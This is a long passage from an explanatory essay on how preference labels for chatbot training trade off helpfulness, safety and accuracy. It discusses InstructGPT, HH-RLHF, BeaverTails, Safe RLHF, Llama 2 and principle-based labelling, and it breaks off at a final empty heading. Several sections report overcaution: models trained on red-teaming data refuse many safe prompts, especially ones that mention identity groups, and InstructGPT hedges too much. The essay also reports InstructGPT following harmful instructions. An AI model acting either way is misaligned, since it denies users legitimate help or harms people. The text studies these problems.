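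On most prompts, the reversal caused no obvious problems. Under the evaluation rule, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required sticking to a supplied text (21% against 41%). One likely reason is that helpfulness and harmlessness seldom conflicted, since only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts contained sensitive content.

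When the criteria did conflict, the models behaved as the training priority would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues write that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even if this could cause real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, the models wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. But the researchers didn't train an InstructGPT model with the evaluation priorities, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this behaviour came from the training priority.

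A criterion can also have side effects when annotators apply it as intended. OpenAI told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

### How a sensible rule can produce a cycle

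Priority with exceptions has a less obvious flaw. The following example uses invented scores, not OpenAI's data, for three responses to one prompt:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 7 |

Suppose the topic isn't high-stakes, a 4-point lead in helpfulness counts as "much more helpful", and a safety gap of 1 point counts as "slight" but a gap of 2 does not. B beats A because it is 4 points more helpful and only 1 point less safe. C beats B for the same reason. But C is 2 points less safe than A, so the exception doesn't apply and A beats C.

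No single reward score can represent these preferences, because B's reward would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. If a developer trained a Bradley-Terry model on equal numbers of the three labels, the best fit would give all three responses the same reward, even if every annotator agreed on every label. The model would then predict that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred.

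If the dataset rarely compared A with C, the reward model would rank C highest, although the rule prefers A to C. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing each new version of a chatbot only with the previous one. Each version might be much more helpful and only slightly less safe than the last, so each would beat the one before it, but the newest could still lose to the first.

OpenAI's annotators ranked all the outputs for a prompt together, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. With these three responses, they would have to break the rule for one pair, and the ranking wouldn't show that they had.

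Psychologists have long debated whether people's preferences form cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people made consistent and predictable intransitive choices under certain conditions. He suggested that they followed a lexicographic semiorder, comparing options on one attribute first and turning to the next only if the difference was small. In one of his tasks, which used simple lotteries for money, someone following this rule might choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar, but the better chance when the difference was noticeable. Several small differences can add up to a large one, as the safety differences do between A and C.

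Later researchers disputed the finding. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, wrote that it remained controversial because Tversky's analysis didn't allow participants to have different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober examined old and new data and concluded that people's choices fit preferences that vary but are always transitive. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research cast doubt on the evidence.

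This debate is about how people choose when they have no written rule. An annotator who follows the example's rule exactly will produce the cycle however the debate is resolved. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. In the example, helpfulness decides two of the pairs and safety decides the third.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they are transitive. The paper assumes that individuals can't have cyclic preferences, but shows that groups can. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the exception rule, a single annotator can create a cycle.

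Some preference models can represent cycles, including one proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) that describes each response with several numbers instead of a single reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the model computes a score for each pair, and that swapping the two responses only reverses the score's sign. A cycle can then work like positions on a clock face. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, and each response beats the one four hours behind it, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

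But a developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should write. One approach treats training as a game between two players who each try to produce the preferred response. If all three preferences are equally strong, the game is like rock-paper-scissors, and the best strategy is to choose each response a third of the time. A third of users would then get A, which is barely helpful, and another third would get C, the least safe response.

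Changing the rule is simpler. With a minimum safety score of 7, the order is C, B, A. With a minimum of 8, C fails and B beats A. Strict priority and weighted sums also avoid cycles, because all three rules let a developer calculate one score for each response without looking at the others.

### Conflicts over instructions, accuracy and clarity

Criteria can conflict even when both responses are safe. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined notes from people who had rechecked preference labels. Some disagreed because they focused on different flaws, such as incompleteness in one response and misinformation in the other.

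The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines mostly cover conflicts like these because NVIDIA filtered out unsafe tasks. They put overall helpfulness first, followed by the order already applied to the egg answers: correctness, clarity, length and complexity. Within correctness, instruction following comes before factual accuracy.

Overall helpfulness already takes all the other criteria into account, so putting it first only looks like strict priority. To give a response 4 out of 5, an annotator has to balance accuracy against clarity, and the guidelines give no general weights for this. The other criteria are most useful when the overall scores are equal or close.

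The guidelines do set point deductions for one fault, responding in a different language from the user's. If a user writes in Chinese, the annotator takes 2 points off for clarity when the response is in English and 4 points when it is in Japanese, on the assumption that the user probably understands English.

How much a fault matters can also depend on the request. Using a bullet list normally affects only clarity, but if the user asked for a table, it is a failure to follow instructions and matters more.

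NVIDIA's order can conflict with OpenAI's evaluation rule. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article in under 50 words. One summary has 45 words and a small factual error, while the other is accurate but has 80 words. Taken literally, NVIDIA's order favours the shorter summary because instruction following comes before accuracy. OpenAI's rule favours the accurate one, because following instructions is part of helpfulness and the shorter summary isn't much more helpful. A serious error would probably change the result under NVIDIA's guidelines, because annotators are also supposed to consider the overall impact of mistakes.

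A question with a false premise creates a sharper conflict, because a response that answers the question as asked will mislead the user. Both companies favour the response that corrects the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The response should refute the premise, and replying "It's not totally clear" isn't good enough.

NVIDIA's annotators should generally prefer a response that addresses a false premise, an ambiguity or a question with no definite answer. But they shouldn't mark a response down for ignoring a mistake if it follows a natural reading of the prompt and doesn't confuse or mislead. For example, someone who asks for the "capitol" of France wants to know the city, so a response can name it without correcting the spelling.

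A rule about false premises has little effect on a model trained on few prompts that contain them. When a user asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it handled such questions badly because few of its training prompts assumed something false.

Clarity seems to have influenced NVIDIA's annotators about as often as accuracy did, judging by their written justifications. Wang and colleagues found keywords related to correctness in 49.4% of the justifications and to clarity or formatting in 49.5%. In the STEM subset, the figures were 62.4% and 56.5%. The annotators may still have followed the order of priority, since clarity is supposed to decide when both responses are equally correct.

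### Do style and confidence outweigh accuracy?

Putting accuracy first in the guidelines works only if annotators notice errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether they do. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten types of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important.

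The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt had much smaller effects.

Part of this difference may arise because factual errors are hard to find. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers scored 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors. If they missed or misidentified many errors, the analysis would underestimate how much real errors affected the ratings.

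In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues examined confidence directly by using hidden instructions to make language models write in an assertive or a cautious tone. They also varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers assessed 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive text and narrower for cautious text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious text than in text written without special instructions, but the crowdworkers reported more. These results exclude refusals, which were much more common with the cautious tone.

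Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence that tone misled people about accuracy, though the researchers knew the purpose of the study and may have been biased themselves.

Annotators' overall impressions also affected how accurate they thought a response was. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses taken from other prompts. Crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although their instructions were to judge whether the statements were true regardless of the request.

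An annotator can therefore undervalue accuracy either by noticing an error and giving it too little weight or by missing it altogether. A trade-off rule can only correct the weighting. The experiments don't show how much such a rule would help, because nobody told the people rating overall quality to put accuracy first.

More recent evidence is less direct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when responses have both strengths and weaknesses, annotators judge them by whichever aspect stands out. Under time pressure, they may also rely on superficial features, such as a confident tone, because checking a fact may take several minutes.

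*Bias in the Loop* (2025) also suggests that effort matters. Its participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work. Those with less favourable attitudes towards AI were more accurate. But the task was to correct labels, not to choose between two responses.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a human's and an AI system's annotations of ableist language. They agreed with the two about equally often on individual sentences. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human's and 32.7% had no preference. The researchers attribute the preference for the AI's annotations to style and structure. This suggests that style can decide between responses that people consider equally accurate, as NVIDIA's guidelines allow, but it doesn't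 suggest that style outweighs accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with suitable incentives, or carefully combining several people's judgements, but they didn't test either remedy. Adding annotators would help little if they all trusted a confident tone.

Fact-checking and expertise address missed errors more directly. NVIDIA encouraged annotators to check claims online and required those working on the STEM subset to have relevant degrees. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. But neither company reported how many more errors these measures caught.

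Asking about accuracy separately from overall quality isn't enough. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive text had been asked specifically whether the response was factually incorrect.

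## Should helpfulness and safety be labelled separately?

An annotator who gives the tablets pair a single label has to weigh the more complete response, the week-by-week schedule, against the safer one, the advice to see a doctor. A developer can instead ask for two separate labels, one for which response is more helpful and one for which is safer. The annotator then doesn't need a trade-off rule, because they can choose the schedule for helpfulness and the advice to see a doctor for safety. But a chatbot gives only one answer, so the developer has to combine the two judgements later.

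### Anthropic's separate conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, its dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In some conversations they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. In others they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

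Labellers judged each pair on only one of the two criteria, so the dataset contains no direct evidence of how often they conflict. But reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, probably because a model trained for helpfulness favours the response that complies with a dangerous request. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data learned both criteria, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

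Asking red-teamers to choose the more harmful response let them fully exploit a model's weaknesses, but it made the data less useful for teaching good behaviour. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the model offers a working method and a refusal. The red-teamer picks the method, and the conversation continues from there. In training, the refusal counts as the better response, but the dataset doesn't show what a chatbot should do after refusing, for example if the user then explains that the neighbour is trapped inside.

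The label also can't show whether a refusal is good or poor. A refusal that suggests calling a locksmith, a bare "I can't help" and a line of random symbols are all less harmful than the working method, so any of them would be chosen over it.

Bai and colleagues believe that this procedure made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend letting conversations continue from the better response instead. Later in 2022, Anthropic also changed its instructions, telling crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022). The paper suggests that this change lowered the scores of models trained to be both helpful and harmless, and raised those of models trained only to be helpful.

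### An audit of the chosen responses

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the "harmless" half of Anthropic's data contains. They read 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that the dataset lists as the less harmful option and sorted them into three groups:

| Type of conversation | Share | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice |
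| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Writes nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions |

The harmful conversations counted as harmless only because the alternative was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". The same problem arises when a labeller prefers 1968 to 1959 as the date of the Moon landing, but here training may reward dangerous advice.

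To find out what models learn from this data, the researchers trained three small, older models with DPO, once on the helpful conversations alone and once on the full dataset. They then counted refusals on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution that contains both safe and unsafe prompts:

| Model | Helpful data: safe prompts refused | Helpful data: unsafe prompts refused | Full data: safe prompts refused | Full data: unsafe prompts refused |
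|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 1.4% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 1.0% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

Training on the red-teaming data made the models refuse unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. Some of these apparent refusals were probably apologies for not understanding, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". GPT-2 used "sorry" in 20% of its responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful data. It may have been copying the many confused responses that crowdworkers had preferred to harmful ones.

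Refusals also depended on whom a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" but 20% of those containing "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming conversations than in the helpful ones, so a model could learn to associate these groups with harm. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%. Its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2%, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing less in general.

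Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a downside of safety. The researchers object that later papers treat this trade-off as inevitable, even when it comes from poor data. Their objection is convincing for safe prompts, where a helpful answer would have harmed nobody. It doesn't apply to requests for dangerous instructions, where the two goals conflict.

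The audit has its own limits, because the researchers read the conversations themselves and only one of them judged each. Even with a sizeable error rate, though, good refusals would be a small minority.

### Two rankings of the same responses

Researchers at Peking University asked for separate judgements of helpfulness and safety on the same responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, which has about 360,000 comparisons for each criterion. Many of its prompts came from data Anthropic published with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

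Annotators first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. A response was "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response had to come above every unsafe one.

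The helpfulness ranking ignored safety. If a user asks for a plan to commit a crime, the guidelines treat a more detailed and practical plan as more helpful. The same response can therefore rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

At the start of the project, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers so often about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Judging safety in a separate stage raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

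The same group also used this labelling method in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Meta's approach for *Llama 2* was closer to Anthropic's. Its annotators compared responses under either helpfulness or safety guidelines, and for safety, Meta told them to focus on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Unlike Anthropic, Meta also recorded which responses in the safety pairs were safe.

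| Project | Both rankings on the same pair? | Separate safe-or-unsafe label? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | No | No |
| BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2, 2023 | No | Yes, for safety pairs |

### Does higher agreement mean better labels?

Dai and colleagues tested the benefit of separate labels by also collecting a single overall preference for the responses from their first round. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but on only 61.65% of overall labels.

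Part of this gain may come from asking easier questions. Two people can agree that the schedule is more complete and the doctor's advice is safer, yet choose different overall winners because they disagree about which matters more. Separate labels don't record that disagreement. If agreement on helpfulness were independent of agreement on safety, two annotators would agree on both for only 46% of pairs.

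The rule that safe responses rank above unsafe ones probably also raises agreement on safety. When annotators see the same safety labels, the rule determines the order of any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. If such pairs made up a quarter of the data and annotators always followed the rule, they would need to agree on only 55% of the remaining pairs to reach 66.53% overall, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

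The gain was also less clear in the larger BeaverTails dataset, where annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Agreement on overall labels in *Safe RLHF* was similar, at 61.65%, although the responses were different. The BeaverTails annotators agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an individual response was safe.

Dai and colleagues also report that researchers who inspected 10% of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. However, the project rejected any batch with an approval rate below 90%, so the higher figure may partly reflect that rule.

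Higher agreement is still useful if it means that annotators understand the question. The developer can then tell whether a response lost because it was vague or because it was dangerous. But agreement on two narrower questions doesn't show that the developer will combine the answers well.

### When both responses are unsafe

A safety ranking alone has the same weakness as any other preference label: it doesn't show whether the better response is good enough. This matters a great deal in red-teaming data, where both responses are often unsafe. Meta divided its Llama 2 safety pairs into three groups:

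| Safety of the two responses | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the preferred response is safe | 18% |
| Both are safe | 47% |
| Both are unsafe | 35% |

Meta excluded pairs in which annotators chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. This rule removes careless labels, but it would also remove the tablets pair if an annotator marked the schedule as unsafe and still considered it the better answer. The rule gives priority to safety whether such a label is a mistake or reflects a considered view that the user needs the information.

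Dai and colleagues use their safe-or-unsafe labels, along with the harmlessness rankings, to train a cost model, which is a reward model for harm. It gives each response a cost, with positive numbers for unsafe responses and negative numbers for safe ones. Its loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(Cm − Cl) − log σ(sm × Cm) − log σ(sl × Cl)

Cm is the cost of the more harmful response and Cl that of the less harmful one. The safety labels set sm and sl to +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference in cost. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

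Suppose a pair contains two unsafe responses, and the cost model gives the more harmful one −1 and the other −2. The order is right, and the first term is 0.31. But both costs are on the safe side of zero, so the other terms add 1.31 and 2.13, for a total of 3.75. If training moves the costs to 3 and 2, the gap is still 1, but both costs are now on the unsafe side of zero and the total falls to 0.49.

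Dai and colleagues interpret the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An outside option also provides a zero point, but annotators use it to reject both responses with one vote, whereas here they label each response separately.

In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe, but put only 74.5% of pairs in the right order. Its classification accuracy was 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two rounds.

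The zero point applies only to safety. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, a factual error is unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, the law or morality, and annotators should ignore correctness when ranking helpfulness. So "1968" and "1959" are both safe answers to the Moon question, and the labels don't show that both are wrong. Separate labels can identify a pair of bad responses only if one of the labelling questions covers what is wrong with them.

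### Two ways to combine the scores

Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. It then trains the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. To do this, it gives each response a combined score:

combined score = reward − λ × cost

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much weight safety gets. The algorithm raises λ when the chatbot's average cost, which measures harm, is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The full method also penalizes the chatbot for drifting from the original model.

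Meta used two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and chose one of the two scores for each response. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

The next table applies both methods to the tablets pair, using invented scores. For Safe RLHF, the schedule has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while the doctor's advice has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. For Llama 2, the schedule scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the doctor's advice scores 0.5 and 0.9.

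| Method | Setting | Schedule | Doctor's advice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Schedule |
| Safe RLHF | λ = 1 | 2 | 3 | Doctor's advice |
| Llama 2 | Prompt tagged | 0.3 | 0.9 | Doctor's advice |
| Llama 2 | Prompt not tagged | 0.8 | 0.5 | Schedule |
| Llama 2 | Not tagged, schedule's safety score is 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Doctor's advice |

In Safe RLHF, the winner can change during training even though the responses and their labels stay the same. The winner depends on λ, which in turn depends on how safe the chatbot's answers to other prompts are. If those answers are mostly safe, λ may fall far enough for the schedule to win.

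The limit on average cost also allows some unsafe responses. If nine out of ten responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 even though the tenth response is clearly unsafe. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to stay below the limit, but they switched to an average because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They used a limit of 0 in the first round and tightened it to −3 in the next two, which leaves less room for unsafe responses.

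Llama 2's rule depends heavily on the tag. Without it, the low threshold lets many unsafe responses through. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. With the tag, helpfulness has no direct effect, so a bare refusal can beat a careful answer if the safety model scores the refusal slightly higher.

The switch can also rank an unsafe response above a safe but useless one, because it compares one response's safety score with the other's helpfulness score. For example, two responses to an untagged prompt might have safety scores of 0.14 and 0.90. The unsafe response's final score is its safety score, 0.14, while the safe response's final score is its helpfulness score, which could be only 0.05.

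### Do separate labels produce a better chatbot?

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B, a small open model, with three rounds of Safe RLHF. On their test prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful.

Ji and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original Alpaca 7B:

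| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, with separate labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| One overall label | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's dataset | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Separate helpfulness label, with harm classifiers in place of the cost model | 74.0% | 64.5% |

Safe RLHF did much better than training on one overall label, but it also used an adjustable multiplier, λ, which the model trained on overall labels did not. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier by keeping the separate labels and fixing λ at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable version. So part of the advantage comes from how Safe RLHF combines the labels. An overall label can't support this adjustment because it has no separate measure of harm.

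The results with harm classifiers suggest that ranking responses by harm matters, as well as labelling them safe or unsafe. The classifiers estimated the probability that a response fell into each of the 14 harm categories, and the highest probability was its harm score, so the chatbot got no direct information about which of two unsafe responses people considered worse.

Meta's results show a smaller difference between reward models for the two goals. Its safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of safety pairs, and its helpfulness model on 62.8%. The gap was wider on helpfulness pairs, at 56.2% for the safety model and 63.2% for the helpfulness model. Meta trained each model on some data from the other category, though, so the two aren't fully separate. Adding 10% helpfulness data to the safety model's training set particularly helped it rank pairs in which both responses were safe,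 where helpfulness can still decide the preference.

### Who makes the trade-off now?

Separate labels shift the trade-off between helpfulness and safety from the annotator to the developer, who chooses the cost limit in Safe RLHF, or the threshold and tagged prompts in Llama 2. One advantage is that the developer can change these settings without relabelling the data. For example, a medical chatbot and a tool for writing crime novels could use the same labels with different limits.

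The disadvantage is that a general setting doesn't adjust to the details of each case. An annotator who reads the tablets pair might notice that the schedule lowers the dose very slowly and decide that the risk is small. Safe RLHF applies the same λ to the tablets prompt and every other prompt in that training step.

A cost, like a reward gap, largely reflects how reliably people make a judgement, not how much damage a response could do. Annotators might all recognise an insult as unsafe but disagree about a subtle error in a dosing schedule. The insult could then get a higher cost, although the error could do far more harm. Asking annotators to rate severity as well would give the developer better information for the trade-off.

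### Can annotators keep the two judgements apart?

Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle to understand "artificially decoupled" criteria, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another on how to rank responses on each criterion separately.

Even the BeaverTails guidelines don't completely separate helpfulness from safety. They tell annotators that a direct refusal is safe, but that a response with advice, facts or moral guidance is safer. If a user asks how to steal from a shop, a refusal that explains the legal risks should therefore rank above a bare "no". This rewards the kind of refusal that couldn't be identified from Anthropic's original labels, but it also includes some helpfulness in the safety ranking. A developer who combines the two scores may count the same good advice twice.

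Helpfulness and safety are easiest to separate when the user wants something that would hurt someone else. A detailed plan for a theft helps the thief and harms the shop. In the tablets pair, the user is also the person at risk. They want to stop taking an antidepressant without becoming ill, so a dangerous schedule is also unhelpful. An annotator who ignores safety when judging helpfulness, as BeaverTails requires, has to judge the schedule as if the user didn't care about becoming ill.

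One judgement may also influence the other without the annotator intending it. BeaverTails annotators saw the safety labels before they ranked helpfulness, and an "unsafe" label could make a response seem less useful. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers rated off-topic responses as less factual. But Ji and colleagues report that their helpfulness model's scores did not correlate significantly with the safety labels. This suggests that annotators didn't mark every unsafe response as unhelpful, though opposite influences on different prompts could cancel out.

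A developer could measure how much judging helpfulness and safety together changes the labels by having one group of annotators judge only helpfulness, another only safety, and a third both. The developer would then compare the third group's labels with those of the other two.

The many safety ties in the PRIMEAPE benchmark suggest that a second ranking would add cost but little information for most everyday prompts. A project could therefore label every response as safe or unsafe, and rank helpfulness and safety separately only when a response is unsafe or the prompt concerns a risky subject. The tablets pair would then get both rankings and the egg pair only one.

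## Who decides when written principles conflict?

When responses get separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the developer has to weigh one against the other. Many developers also write general principles for a chatbot and have annotators or AI judges apply them. But Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify in advance how to trade one off against the other.

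Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religion for a comedy night. Response A is a sharp joke that some believers would find hurtful. Response B declines and offers a joke about airports. Free speech favours A and avoiding harm favours B, so an annotator who picks B has put avoiding harm first, though the label doesn't record that priority.

A trade-off rule like InstructGPT's limits an annotator's freedom to set priorities in this way, but doesn't remove it.

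### How often do principles settle the answer?

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much freedom annotators have. They call this freedom alignment discretion, by analogy with the discretion judges have when laws conflict or are unclear. Preference labelling lacks the explanations and precedents that courts produce, because annotators record only a label.

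The researchers used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that gathered public input on how a chatbot should behave. The principles include "be helpful", "be obedient", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each preference pair, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and one principle at a time. GPT-4o chose the response that followed the principle better, or neither if the principle was irrelevant or the difference unclear. They repeated each question with the responses swapped and discarded the few cases where the order changed the answer.

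The 21 verdicts put every pair into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails. Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Each of the 21 principles was indifferent on more than half the pairs in both datasets.

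A longer list of principles wouldn't remove the need for judgement. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles makes indifference rarer but probably creates more conflicts. More specific principles conflict less often, but they also apply to fewer pairs.

### When annotators go against principles that agree

In a consensus pair, the principles favour the same response, so the annotator has nothing to decide. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator picks the other one, excluding pairs on which the annotator has no preference. An annotator who chose at random would have an arbitrariness of 50%.

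| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, helpfulness only | – | 20.0% |
| People, safety only | – | 14.0% |
| Reward model trained on the labels (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model trained on the labels (Mistral 7B) | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

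GPT-4o scored best because it had also supplied the verdicts on each principle, so its score mostly reflected agreement with its own verdicts. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also acknowledge that deciding whether a response "rejects cruelty" already takes some discretion.

"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for the choices of HH-RLHF's human annotators, who never saw these 21 principles. A consensus can consist of a single principle. Suppose only one principle separates two answers about a traffic fine, and under it the better answer is the one that sounds a little less like professional advice. If the annotator prefers the other answer because it is clearer, the choice counts as arbitrary. The 28.9% therefore includes labels chosen for good reasons that aren't on the list, as well as careless ones.

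### Which principle wins?

The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with the first.

In one HH-RLHF pair, a user wants to convince a friend to adopt atheism. The first response asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, and the second asks whether the user understands how belief in God can be good for the friend. GPT-4o found that "be helpful" and "be obedient" favoured the first response, while "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favoured the second. The human annotator chose the second. This label therefore counts as four wins, because each of the two principles favouring the second response beat both of those favouring the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the annotator, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred the first response.

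If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in ten pairs and the annotator sides with "avoid harm" in seven, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 70%. Buyl and colleagues combine all such percentages into a priority score for each principle, using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model. If these were the only two principles, "avoid harm" would score 0.85 higher.

On the HH-RLHF dataset, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom.

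Buyl and colleagues object that free speech, a fundamental right, ranks below "be helpful" for many annotators. But under the full wording of the principle, the AI should not censor even potentially harmful or offensive content. Anthropic collected these labels to identify the less harmful response, so a low rank for free speech may largely reflect the task rather than the annotators' views on free speech in general.

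The researchers also compared whole rankings by measuring the share of principle pairs that two annotators put in a different order. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models trained on human labels differed from people on 14.3% and 20.5% of principle pairs. The chatbots trained with those reward models differed from people on 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly more than before training (69.0% and 39.1%). It seems that the reward models learned people's priorities but the chatbots did not.

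This test asked the chatbots to compare two responses, though they had been trained to write them. Small models may also be poor judges. A chatbot could write answers that reflect the annotators' priorities but fail to recognise those priorities in answers it didn't write.

Larger models differed from people too. On HH-RLHF, the discrepancy was 35.1% for GPT-4o, 36.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DeepSeek-V3 was the closest of the three to people, at 16.1%. A developer who replaces people with an AI judge may therefore change which principles take priority, even if the written list stays the same.

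### Can more precise rules remove the need for judgement?

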